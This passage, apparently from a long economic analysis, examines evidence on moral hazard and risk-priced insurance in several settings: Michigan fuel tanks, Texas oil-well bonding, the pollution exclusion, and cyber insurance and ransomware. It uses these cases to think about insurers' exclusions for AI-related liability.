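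Premiums also suggest that many of the reported leaks were old. After 1995, Michigan reported 5.78 leaks per 100 active facilities each year. Even at $60,000 each, the low end for a typical small cleanup at the time, cleaning up these leaks would have cost about $3,500 per facility per year. Private insurance added only $1,000 to $3,000 a year to the costs of a station that met federal standards, so insurers probably weren't paying for all of these leaks.

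The timing of leak discoveries could also matter. North Carolina's Department of Environmental Quality notes that owners often discover leaks when they upgrade their tanks. Michigan first declared its fund insolvent in November 1992, then rescued it with a plan to phase it out. Owners who expected the fund to close had a reason to dig up their tanks and report leaks while it still paid. A rush of early reports would raise Michigan's rate before 1995 and lower it afterward. Leaving out 1995 removes only the last part of that rush.

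Michigan's owners are unlikely to have hidden leaks on a large scale. If they had been concealing old leaks, reports from stations about to close should have fallen after the switch. Instead, those stations reported about 24 leaks a year per 100 active facilities, up from 10 before the switch. The Illinois figure after 1995 was 13. Some of the measured improvement probably reflects when owners looked for leaks, but it's hard to explain all of it that way.

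### Older tanks and missing dates

Tank age doesn't fully explain why Michigan improved faster. Its tanks were older to begin with, with a median age of 14 years in 1990, compared with 11 in Illinois and 10 in Indiana. Old tanks leak most, and owners everywhere had to upgrade or remove them by 1998, so Michigan might have improved faster without any change in insurance. But if age were the whole explanation, Michigan's leak rate should have approached Illinois's from above. It fell below Illinois's in most years after 1995, although Michigan's tanks were still older in 2003. Michigan's reason for closing its fund wasn't that the problem was going away, since consultants had told the state in 1995 to expect more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998.

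The records lack installation dates for 14 percent of tanks in Michigan, 53 percent in Illinois and 64 percent in Indiana. Yin and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming that a tank without a date resembled dated tanks in the same state that closed in the same year. The assumption doesn't affect the number of leaks, so it is very unlikely to have produced the overall result. It does affect estimates of which stations were active, and therefore the even split between closed and surviving stations. They rely mainly on Illinois because the dated tanks in Indiana seem to be unusually new.

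A more serious weakness is that only one state switched. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for some other change in Michigan at about the same time. One possible example is a Michigan law that barred suppliers from delivering fuel to any tank that inspectors had red-tagged for breaking the rules. Owners might have upgraded to avoid a red tag, whatever their insurer charged. Nine more states closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007, and the authors say in a Cato Institute article that they would like to see those cases analyzed too.

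The switch changed more than pricing. Private insurers also refused to cover some tanks, set deductibles, sent out newsletters about leak prevention and gave discounts to owners who hired approved maintenance firms. The study measures the combined effect of the premiums and these other changes. Premiums probably contributed the most, but nobody has measured their effect separately.

### Priced cover is not the same as no cover

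Michigan always required its station owners to carry insurance. In their companion paper on insurance mandates, Yin and colleagues point out that such a requirement is fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check that an owner has a policy, not that the owner maintains the tanks. This was an advantage in Michigan, which had 21 full-time inspectors for about 25,000 facilities.

The study therefore compares risk-priced cover with flat-price cover, both under a mandate. With a blanket exclusion and no mandate, owners would have neither kind of cover. Whether they would then be more careful than they were under the state fund depends on their assets, as it did for the two chemical manufacturers.

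For an owner with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early costs $2,700. Suppose new tanks would cut the chance of a $125,000 leak that year by 4 percentage points. Under the state fund, the owner would save almost nothing by replacing them, and so waits. With private insurance, the owner would save $3,300 in premiums, and so replaces them. An uninsured owner with plenty of money would also replace them, because that saves $5,000 in expected cleanup costs. An uninsured owner with only $50,000 to lose would save just $2,000, and so waits. The Michigan study supports the predictions about the state fund and private insurance, but it can't be used to test the two about uninsured owners.

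Neither system covered old contamination that Michigan owners hadn't claimed for before the fund closed. *Michigan's Backlog Story*, by the interstate water commission NEIWPCC, reports that the fund's insolvency left owners to pay for thousands of leaks themselves. About 8,000 are still open some thirty years later, though the fund's failure is only one of several causes. In 2014 Michigan created another fund, with a standard deductible of $50,000. It pays only for leaks that happened after 2014, which excludes more than 90 percent of the backlog.

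## How did polluters behave when they were uninsured?

Michigan's station owners always had to carry cover of some kind, so we can't tell from their leaks how they would have behaved without it. Oil and gas producers in Texas are a closer comparison. Until 2002, most of them had no insurer covering the wells they might abandon. The state then required every producer to find one or put up its own money. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to measure how the chance of escaping costs through bankruptcy had affected the industry.

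A well that has stopped producing needs a cement plug to keep oil and salt water from leaking through it into groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars and earns nothing. If the owner goes out of business first, the state has to plug the "orphan" well at public expense. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* gives three reasons why orphan wells were multiplying. Operators could put off plugging an idle well year after year by paying $100. Owners sold declining wells to firms with lower and lower costs, until the last owner couldn't afford the plug. And a few operators bought idle wells only to sell the equipment and go out of business.

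*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, counts about 5,300 producers in Texas in 2001, most with revenues below $1 million. The smallest firms together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas but left almost all the orphan wells and committed 95 percent of the rule violations. Texas collected only about a third of the fines it imposed in 2001 and 2002, mainly because the firms that owed the rest had closed and had no assets.

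### A bond for every producer

Texas had required bonds since 1991, but a producer with a clean four-year record could pay $100 a year instead, and three quarters of license renewals used that option. A June 2001 law nearly eliminated the option. Each producer now needed either a bond of $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond, which started at $25,000 for up to ten wells and rose to $250,000 for more than 100. Nearly all bonded firms bought their bonds from insurers.

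If the producer abandons a well, the insurer pays the state up to the bond's limit and then tries to recover the money from the producer. A firm with assets therefore still pays for its own carelessness, so a bond creates less moral hazard than an ordinary liability policy. For a firm without assets, the incentive to be careful depends on the price of the bond.

The price of a bond depended heavily on the firm's risk. Most firms paid between 1 and 2.5 percent of the bond's value each year, but firms with weak finances or a bad safety record could face rates above 10 or even 15 percent, and insurers sometimes wanted collateral as well. A $25,000 bond would cost $500 a year at 2 percent and $3,000 at 12 percent. A fifth of Texas producers had annual revenues below about $27,000, so the higher rate could take more than a tenth of their revenue. Insurers could price by risk partly because the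 state published each firm's record of violations, whereas no comparable public record exists for businesses that run chatbots.

### Who left the industry?

The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, enforced the rule when each firm renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. A firm's renewal month depended on the date of its first filing, not on how it ran its wells. During that year, some firms therefore needed bonds while similar firms did not yet. Boomhower checked that firms in different renewal months had similar output and found no sign that firms had moved their dates to delay the requirement.

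Boomhower's online appendix to the published article gives the percentage of firms that left the industry each year (years run from March to February):

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| All firms | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

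The requirement pushed out an extra 5 to 7 percent of firms, after accounting for oil prices and existing trends. Neighboring Louisiana, which didn't change its rules, had no similar jump in exits. Fewer Texas firms than usual left in 2003, so some that left in 2002 had probably been close to leaving anyway.

The firms that left were worse risks than the ones that stayed. According to the thesis, 22 percent of them would have needed more than two years' revenue to plug all their wells, compared with under 10 percent of the firms that stayed. The firms that left had also broken water protection rules 42 percent more often per well.

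Most wells owned by firms that went out of business kept producing under new owners, since other operators took over about 88 percent of the leases. Small firms that stayed in business also sold leases. In the year of the rollout, 15.6 percent of the leases belonging to the smallest 60 percent of firms changed hands, compared with 9 percent in the years before and after. Larger firms with better records gained most of this production.

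Small firms that stayed also produced about 5 percent less once they had bonds. The same comparison shows almost no effect in the three years before and the three years after, so license renewal itself wasn't the cause. Part of the lost production moved to other firms, but Boomhower concludes that some high-cost production stopped altogether, and that its social costs may have exceeded its benefits.

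### Did the survivors take more care?

Before the bond requirement, firms that left the industry orphaned a total of about 16 wells a month. After February 2003, when every departing firm should have had a bond, that number fell to about 3. The drop was abrupt and concentrated among smaller firms, and it came when the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts it would.

But the data don't show that any given firm became more careful. A firm that closed in 2004 had already passed an insurer's checks, and many of the firms most likely to walk away from their wells had left during the rollout. Because only departing firms orphan wells, the data can't separate greater care from this change in which firms remained.

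Violations of water protection rules provide a better test, because firms commit them while they are still operating. Violations per lease fell by 22 to 24 percent after the law passed. In the thesis, which uses slightly different data, they fell by 19 percent for all firms and 16 percent for firms that were in business both before and after the rollout, so most of the improvement came from survivors. Violations fell only among small drillers, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the article. Large drillers had enough assets to pay for their pollution with or without a bond, so they had no reason to change.

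This evidence is weaker than the evidence on which firms left. Violations are too rare for Boomhower to compare bonded and unbonded firms month by month, so the study compares the years before the law with the years after it, and other changes could have contributed to the improvement. Boomhower finds that the other oil and gas rules Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, but the House committee mentions that from November 2000 the Commission required a bond for any well that had been idle for three years. That earlier rule could explain some of the gradual improvement, though not the abrupt fall in orphan wells more than two years later.

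Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, far more than violations did. This is probably weak evidence of the bonds' effect. The small firms that left almost all the orphan wells had caused only about 40 percent of blowouts, so even if they had stopped having any, the total would have fallen by only about 40 percent. Something else must have made the larger firms safer or changed who was drilling. Subtracting the change in Louisiana reduces the fall to 51 percent, which is still too large for the bonds alone to explain.

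The data on orphan wells and violations support the prediction that a judgment-proof firm takes more care when it has to buy risk-priced cover, while a solvent firm changes little. A blanket exclusion would reverse this effect only for firms that already had such cover. The Texas producers had gone without it for years because nobody required them to buy it.

### A small bond and a large harm

The bonds worked although they were small, which shows that an insurer can encourage a specific, cheap safeguard without covering the worst disaster it guards against. At $2 a foot, the average Texas well needed a bond of about $6,600. Boomhower estimates the harm from an orphan well at roughly $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, and warns that the estimate depends on strong assumptions. A $6,600 bond can't make a firm pay for polluting a town's water supply, but it roughly matched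 the Commission's estimate of the cost of plugging a well, the precaution that firms had been skipping.

The same low limit helps to explain why the problem came back. The number of orphan wells in Texas fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, according to the law firm GDHM, but by August 2015 it had risen to 9,715. The state was by then paying about $17,000 to plug each one. (Some of the earlier fall came from the state's own plugging program.)

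Firms can still get rid of wells they don't want to plug. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a study of well sales across the United States by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that owners often sell low-revenue wells, especially to firms that have low revenues themselves. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. In Texas in 2002, by contrast, leases had moved toward larger firms. The difference may be that most owners' bonds are now too small to matter, since plugging a typical well costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

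### Companies that put their hazards elsewhere

Larger companies can also shield their assets from liability by moving dangerous work into smaller ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for evidence of this in the number of small firms that entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which may take decades to cause disease. A company that uses a small contractor or a spun-off subsidiary to handle such a substance has years to move its money before anyone sues.

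Courts began to hold companies liable for these slow hazards more often in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins link that change to large shifts in how many small corporations entered the riskier sectors, and conclude that companies may have been divesting hazardous work on a significant scale. They don't observe how carefully those small firms worked. Dangerous industries may also have attracted small firms in the 1970s for other reasons, and in theory greater liability can, through its effect on the market, draw in new firms that are able to pay damages.

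Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* casts some doubt on the link. It compares toxic releases across US states as they adopted strict liability for pollution and finds that the number of small firms didn't necessarily grow in response. Small firms may instead have specialized in riskier processes.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) comes closer to measuring care. It studies the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some lower courts had treated parents more harshly than others, so the decision gave new protection to the parents of some subsidiaries and changed little for the rest. Toxic emissions from subsidiaries whose parents gained protection rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. These subsidiaries seem to have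 invested less in pollution controls, not to have produced more.

That result shows what happens when an owner's money moves out of claimants' reach while the plant and its products stay the same. It is relevant to the larger chemical manufacturer, which has more reason to put its reactor into a subsidiary once an exclusion takes effect. Emissions rose by less than a tenth, so most of these subsidiaries' reasons for controlling pollution, such as regulation and reputation, evidently remained.

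### The pollution exclusion

None of these firms had lost insurance coverage. The closest precedent to the AI exclusions in which firms did lose coverage is the pollution exclusion written by American insurers. From 1966, the standard general liability policy covered damage that built up gradually, provided the policyholder neither expected nor intended it. Insurers soon began to worry about slow leaks from factories and dumps, and in 1970 they started to exclude pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental". The standard policy adopted that wording in 1973. Insurers would still pay for damage from a tank that burst, but they thought the new wording excluded damage from one that had leaked for ten years.

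Courts disagreed about whether "sudden" meant "abrupt" or merely "unexpected", and the second reading restored coverage for many slow leaks. In the mid-1980s insurers adopted the "absolute pollution exclusion", which dropped the exception for sudden accidents and was included in the standard form from 1986. Like CG 40 47, it applied regardless of how careful the policyholder had been.

The exclusion left large firms with more options than small ones. Specialist pollution policies had existed since the 1970s, but many insurers stopped selling them just as general policies stopped covering pollution, a problem that owners of fuel tanks ran into. Large corporations could carry the risk themselves or set up their own insurers. Groups of them founded ACE in 1985 and XL in 1986, both in Bermuda, to replace many kinds of high-limit liability cover that had become scarce. In 1986 Congress also made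 it easier for businesses in the same line of work to insure one another. A small metal plating shop had few of these options and would usually have had to go without insurance.

No study seems to isolate how the pollution exclusion affected firms' care. Nearly all general liability insurers adopted it at about the same time, so few firms still had the old cover to compare with the rest. The federal inventory of toxic releases, which later researchers rely on, starts with releases in 1987, after the exclusion had become standard.

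The effect of being uninsured is hard to isolate mainly because of Superfund, the federal law of December 1980 that made companies pay to clean up hazardous waste sites, even if they had done nothing wrong or had dumped the waste legally decades before. Superfund gave insurers a reason to write the absolute exclusion, but it also gave polluters a reason to be careful. A company that bought better storage tanks in 1987 may have been responding to the exclusion or to Superfund itself. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* finds that similar state liability laws reduced both the number and the severity of toxic releases, so Superfund could have had a substantial effect of its own. Congress also tightened the rules on hazardous waste in 1984, and a month later the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and frightened the chemical industry.

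Much of the money at stake was for old pollution, such as waste buried in 1960, that no precaution taken in 1986 could prevent. Companies often went on claiming for it under their old policies, which the new exclusion didn't affect. The exclusion could change incentives only for future pollution. Theory suggests that it pushed large chemical companies to take more care but left the plating shop with less to lose than the damage it might cause. That fits the evidence from Texas, but nobody has tested it on the exclusion itself.

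### When the law requires cover that nobody sells

Operators of hazardous waste sites faced both the exclusion and a legal duty to insure. Federal rules from the early 1980s required them to show that they could pay at least $1 million for a sudden accident. Operators of landfills and waste ponds also had to show that they could pay $3 million for gradual damage, which insurers least wanted to cover. The 1984 law gave operators of land disposal sites with temporary permits until November 8, 1985 to certify that they met these requirements and were monitoring their groundwater. Those who didn't certify had to stop taking waste.

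Roughly two thirds of these sites failed to certify and lost their permission to operate. Missing insurance was one reason, but many sites also hadn't installed proper monitoring wells, and some owners had been planning to close. Because insurance was mandatory, though, a site that met every technical standard could still be shut down if no insurer would sell it a policy.

The ban didn't apply equally, because a company with enough assets could pass a financial test instead of buying insurance, and from 1986 the EPA also accepted a guarantee from a parent company. The ban shut out firms with neither insurance nor money, which also have the weakest reason to be careful. That is much safer than letting them operate uninsured, but it is crude, because a small operator with an excellent site had no way to prove the site was good. Closing a landfill also doesn't remove the waste, and an owner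 who has lost the income from a site may be less able to look after it.

Texas had a milder version of the same problem in 2002. The House committee heard that some insurers would issue a bond only if the producer handed over its full value in cash. Such a bond shifts hardly any risk to the insurer, and for a producer without spare cash, the demand amounted to a refusal. Charles Matthews, one of the three Railroad Commissioners, suspected insurers of being too cautious. The state's insurance commissioner noted that producers had forfeited only two bonds since 1995, for a total of $100,000. But insurers had been willing to write those bonds, so their record is little evidence about the producers they had turned away.

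The legislature had foreseen that some firms might not find a bond, so until September 2004 it let producers pay the state a nonrefundable annual fee of 12.5 percent of the bond's value instead. A producer with a clean record could also apply to pay just $1,000 if it proved that three insurers had refused it or quoted 12 percent or more. By early October 2002, the Commission had received 265 such applications and granted one. A few days later, it granted two more and turned down 17. The committee complained that this defeated the purpose of phasing in the requirement and recommended making the exemption easier to get.

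The bonding rules put very little oil production at risk. By the end of June 2002, producers that had found a bond or a bank's letter of credit accounted for 95 percent of the state's production, while those that applied for the exemption produced 0.14 percent of its oil. The state comptroller, Carole Keeton Rylander, warned that the rules were driving small producers out of business and so adding to the number of abandoned wells. That may have been true for a few months, while firms were leaving before they needed a bond, but over the following years departing firms abandoned far fewer wells than before.

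## Did cyber insurance make its buyers more secure?

Insurers in Texas could look up an oil producer's violations before they priced a bond. Cyber insurers have no such register, and they can't easily see how a company protects its passwords or whether it installs security updates. AI insurers have the same difficulty, and they often compare their market with cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers risk "repeating the costly ambiguity that plagued cyber insurance".

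### How cyber risk left ordinary policies

In the 1990s, few general policies mentioned hackers or viruses, so a business that lost data could try to claim for it as damaged property. ISO ruled out that argument in 2001 by stating in its standard liability policy that electronic data isn't tangible property. It added an exclusion for lost data in 2004, and in 2014 it published a form that excludes liability for exposing personal information. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes how insurers also fought claims over data breaches in court.

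Silent cover lasted longer in property insurance. In 2017, the NotPetya malware disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay, citing their policies' war exclusions, but courts in New Jersey sided with Merck. From 2020, Lloyd's of London made its insurers state in each property policy whether it covered cyber losses.

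The first separate cyber policies date from the late 1990s, before ISO's exclusions, so the usual sequence of silent cover, exclusions and then separate policies is too simple. Businesses losing silent cover to the exclusions could therefore buy a replacement, but most didn't. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) reports that only about a third of US companies, and barely 5 percent of manufacturers, had bought any cyber insurance.

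It is hard to tell whether the exclusions made companies spend more on security. In theory, losing cover that insurers had never priced should have made them spend more, or at least no less. Testing this would require companies' security budgets from before and after they lost the cover, and insurers rarely collected those figures. Only one of the 34 application forms that Romanosky and colleagues examined included a question about how much the applicant spent on security. The main studies of cyber insurance deal with policy wording, prices and ransoms, and don't answer the question.

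The law also changed at about the same time. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data, and more than half the states had similar laws by 2007. Customers who learned of a breach could sue. A company that encrypted its customer records in 2005 may therefore have been responding to these laws rather than to ISO's exclusions, much as a chemical company in the 1980s may have been responding to Superfund.

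### What insurance should do to security

Suppose the furniture retailer keeps its orders on a system that staff can reach from home with a password. Each year the retailer has a 4 percent chance of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. An attack would cost the retailer $500,000. Multi-factor authentication would cost $6,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack to 1 percent.

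If the retailer is uninsured, authentication saves it $15,000 a year in expected losses, so it pays the $6,000. If it has a policy with a $25,000 deductible and a flat premium, authentication saves it only $750, so it doesn't buy it. If the premium depends on security, authentication also lowers the premium by a share, s, of the $14,250 it saves the insurer in expected payments. The retailer then gains $750 plus s times $14,250, and will buy authentication once s reaches about 0.37.

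This retailer would have bought authentication even without insurance. As with the chemical manufacturers, insurance priced on a company's security leads to better security than no insurance mainly when the company underestimates the danger or couldn't survive the loss. The common claim that cyber insurance raises security spending when insurers can see and price it, and lowers spending when they can't, therefore overstates the benefit of pricing.

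Both problems are probably common. The Geneva Association (2026) notes that many cyber incidents still start with basic faults such as weak passwords and unpatched software. Some of the affected companies may have decided the fix wasn't worth the money, but it seems more likely that many had never thought about it. A good insurer could therefore have made its customers more secure than they would have been without it.

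To do that, the insurer has to know what its customers are doing, but it usually sees only part of it. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, a 2025 model of security spending, mentions one way around this. A small company can hand its security over to the insurer or a security company that works with it. The insurer then knows what protection the customer has, because the insurer or its partner supplies it.

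### What insurers charged for

Insurers file prices as well as exclusions with state regulators. Romanosky and colleagues collected 235 cyber insurance filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dating from 2007 to 2017. Of these, 69 contained a distinct schedule for calculating premiums:

| What the premium depended on | Number of schedules |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the buyer | 15 |
| A broad hazard group | 4 |
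| Standard factors such as industry and past claims | 11 |
| Standard factors and the buyer's security | 39 |

In 30 of the 69 schedules, a company couldn't lower its premium by improving its security, except perhaps later through a better claims record. These flat rates were mostly for small businesses. In slides about the same research, Romanosky and colleagues show how one insurer set its flat rate. It multiplied a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a computer attack by an average loss of $49,800 to get an expected loss of $99.60, then charged every buyer $153 to allow for profit.

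The other 39 schedules rewarded security, at least on paper. One California insurer asked whether the applicant had a written security policy and whether it reviewed that policy every year. The insurer multiplied the premium by 0.8 to 0.9 if both answers were yes, and by 1.1 to 1.2 if both were no. On a $10,000 premium, the difference is $2,000 to $4,000. An insurer that multiplied three factors with this range could charge its worst applicant over three times as much as its best.

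But Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers generally asked whether an applicant had written policies, not what was in them. A company could therefore get the discount by paying a consultant to write a policy that its staff never read. The application forms also focused more on how much sensitive data a company held than on how it had built its network.

The insurers also knew little about which safeguards prevented losses. Several told regulators that they had based their prices on those of competitors, which the slides paraphrase as "We're using someone else's guess". One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another used ten years of data on fiduciary liability insurance, which covers the mismanagement of things like pension plans, to estimate how cyber losses would grow. Prices in these filings often depended on what applicants said about their security, but there is little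 reason to think the discounts matched the reduction in risk.

The filings also don't show how many policies insurers sold under each schedule, and they leave out surplus lines insurers, which sell much of the country's cyber cover.

### A race to ask fewer questions

Early cyber insurers tried to make their customers more secure. Around 2000, AIG took 25 percent off the premiums of customers whose security had passed an outside audit. The broker InsureTrust sent its own auditors to test clients' networks and tell them how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated that the best companies in the business spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping customers avoid losses.

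Cyber insurance was very profitable, which attracted competitors. According to Woods and Wolff, companies then bought from the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest requirements, so insurers that inspected networks thoroughly lost customers. An insurer could ask little of its customers because claims were low. In 2018 the median US cyber insurer paid out 35 percent of its premiums in claims, compared with 62 percent for property and casualty insurance overall.

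Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, treat the history of cyber insurance as a warning. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to help the market grow, because it hoped insurers would spread good security practices. The market grew, but in their view it "does little to actually strengthen" its customers' security. They write that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, which leads the company to think its security doesn't matter.

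That claim is stronger than what the rate filings show, since more than half of the schedules included security questions. The claim and the filings are consistent if the discounts were small in practice or if nearly everybody gave the right answers. Schwarcz and Wolff's more persuasive point is that an insurer can't tell from a questionnaire whether a safeguard works. A company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for a few old accounts, and a hacker may need only one.

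Insurers also failed to learn much from their own claims. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers whom insurers hire after a breach sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because the victims could use it in court. The insurer then saves money on the lawsuit but can't tell whether the customer's safeguards failed or were never switched on. If AI insurers do the same, the retailer's insurer might pay for a hundred bookcase accidents without finding out whether any of the retailers had staff checking the chatbot.

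Insurers had more influence after an attack. Most gave customers a list of approved lawyers and investigators, negotiated lower fees with them, and monitored their work across many claims. These services were useful for reducing losses, but they didn't keep hackers out. Lawsuits were the biggest cost of a data breach at the time, so hiring a lawyer early may well have saved an insurer more than inspecting networks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies still encourage customers to manage the consequences of an attack more than to prevent one.

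From 2014, some security companies offered warranties that paid a customer if their product failed to stop an attack. These companies could see their customers' systems and set much stricter conditions than insurers did. To qualify for a $5 million warranty from Rubrik, which sells backup services, a customer had to complete regular health checks and fix any problems found. But the warranties covered very little. Rubrik offered the full amount only to customers who stored five petabytes of data with it, and its warranty didn't cover threats to publish stolen files. A salesperson at another company boasted to Woods or Wolff that the company had never paid a claim.

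### The ransomware years

Ransomware made cyber insurance much less profitable. The largest US cyber insurers typically paid out about a quarter of their premiums in claims in 2018 and about three quarters in 2021. Insurers hadn't expected this, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some began to refuse cover to companies without multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack.

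This period is the best evidence for the opposing view, that insurers can raise standards when their own money is at risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard across industries. It dates their nervousness to the 2010s, but most insurers were asking for less then, so the claim fits the years after 2019 better. Even then, Microsoft, Google and many regulators were also pushing companies to adopt multi-factor authentication.

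Some insurers also stopped relying on applicants' answers. They scanned customers' systems over the internet, as a hacker would, and warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were using. One start-up reported that its ransomware claims fell by 65 percent between April and September 2020. It had an interest in publishing that number, and Woods and Wolff give no comparison group. Still, a fall that large is hard to dismiss, because ransomware claims were rising across the industry that year.

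The industry's finances improved in 2022, when the largest insurers typically paid out about half of their premiums, but that isn't good evidence of better security. For the 13 large insurers with figures for both years in Woods and Wolff's table, premiums rose by a third, from $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion. Their claims, estimated by multiplying each insurer's premiums by the share it paid out, rose from about $2.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Insurers did better mainly because they collected more money. If much of that money came from new customers, claims per customer fell, but Woods and Wolff point out that the war in Ukraine may also have disrupted the gangs.

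The new requirements did not always work, either. WeLiveSecurity (2025), a blog run by the security company ESET, repeats a statistic from a conference talk that 45 percent of new cyber claims in the first half of 2025 came through remote-access systems without multi-factor authentication. These companies were insured, and insurers had begun to demand this safeguard several years earlier. The requirement may still work where companies follow it, because the few that ignore it would then produce a large share of the remaining claims. If only 10 percent of customers had a remote-access system without the safeguard, for example, they would have been about seven times as likely as the others to make a claim. But the figure does show that many insurers either weren't requiring the safeguard on every system or weren't checking for it.

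The tightening also worked mostly through refusals and had less effect on prices. Adam Abresch of the insurance broker Acrisure told Cybersecurity Dive that companies with good monitoring software can get cover but don't always get a lower premium, a smaller deductible or broader terms. If the retailer wants a policy, it has a strong reason to install the required authentication but little reason to go further.

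### Did insurers change companies or choose them?

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 retailers already use multi-factor authentication and that an insurer accepts only those 500. With the attack rates from the earlier example, the insured retailers will suffer about 5 attacks a year and the uninsured ones about 20. The insurer could advertise that its customers suffer a quarter as many attacks, even though it has changed nobody's behavior. Selection can also make insured companies look less secure, because companies that expect attacks are more eager to buy insurance.

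The method Boomhower used in Texas might separate the two effects. Cyber insurers usually introduced the new requirements at renewal, so a researcher could compare companies that had just renewed with similar ones whose renewal was still months away. The researcher could scan both groups' systems from outside to see whether the companies that had renewed had become more secure.

The industry's recent evidence doesn't show that cyber insurance made its buyers more secure. In a summary of its report, the Geneva Association (2026) says the evidence suggests that insurers influence their customers' security. It then says that 92 percent of the potential losses customers reported fell within their cover. That helps answer the common complaint that cyber insurers don't pay, but it doesn't show whether customers became harder to attack. If anything, reliable payment increases moral hazard.

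Regulators' figures don't show whether insurance improved security either. According to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, claims rose by almost 40 percent in 2024, to nearly 50,000, while the number of policies hardly changed. The rise may simply reflect more attacks. The report also cites the broker Aon, which says its US clients' average ransom payment fell by 77 percent that year and credits better controls and negotiation. But Aon makes money by arranging insurance, and a few very large payments can greatly change an average.

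Total US cyber premiums also fell for the first time in 2024, by 7 percent. Falling prices are a sign of competition, which led insurers to shorten their questionnaires before 2018, so the stricter requirements may not last.

### Do insured victims pay larger ransoms?

The most direct evidence on moral hazard concerns what companies do after an attack. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues analyzed 382 ransomware attacks from 2019 to 2022, mostly on organizations in the Netherlands. The cases came from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims recover. Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much, after controlling for factors such as revenue and whether the attackers had stolen data.

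The unadjusted difference is larger, with insured companies paying an average of €708,105 and uninsured ones €133,016, according to The Record. It also reports that 28 percent of 430 victims paid, which is only about 120 payments. The average payment was €431,000 and the median €35,000, so a few very large ransoms must account for much of the total. The estimate of 2.8 probably has the right direction, but the sample is too small to rely much on the exact number.

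Insurance didn't seem to make ransomware victims more likely to pay. The University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* reports this result from the Dutch research, and *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) also found no evidence that insurance raises the rate of payment. The later study isn't independent confirmation, because it uses largely the same set of 481 incidents. Both studies found that victims who could restore all their files from backups were much less likely to pay.

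The Dutch researchers suggest that insured victims pay more because of moral hazard, since a company spending its insurer's money has less reason to haggle. Attackers may also find the insurance policy among the files they steal and set their demand accordingly. Or companies with more valuable data may be more likely to buy insurance, which adjusting for revenue wouldn't fully correct. Only the first two explanations mean that insurance raises ransoms. However, insurers often supply professional negotiators, who should bring ransoms down.

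None of this shows that insured companies neglect security before an attack. A company could have excellent defenses and still pay too large a ransom when they fail. But larger ransoms make attacks more profitable, which encourages criminals to attack other companies, insured or not. Insurers don't charge for that harm, even if they price each customer's own risk perfectly, because most of the future victims are companies they don't insure.

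Insurance also can't explain most of the growth in ransoms. One professional negotiator saw the average payment rise nearly 190-fold, from $6,000 in 2018 to $1.13 million in 2025. Most AI accidents, such as a falling bookcase, have no close equivalent to a ransom demand. The nearest is probably a plaintiff's lawyer asking for more money after learning that the retailer has a large policy.

### How much of the benefit reached the premium?

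These prices give a rough idea of s. Suppose a safeguard cuts an insurer's expected claims by a fraction r and earns the customer a discount of a fraction d on its premium. If the insurer expects to pay out a fraction L of the premium in claims, then

s = d / (r × L).

For the 30 schedules that left out security, d is zero, so s is zero for every safeguard. For the California insurer that asked about written security policies, changing both answers from no to yes cut the premium by about 26 percent, using the midpoint of each range. If L was 0.35, as for the median insurer in 2018, and a good security policy halved the claims, s would have been about 1.5, meaning the discount was larger than the saving in claims.

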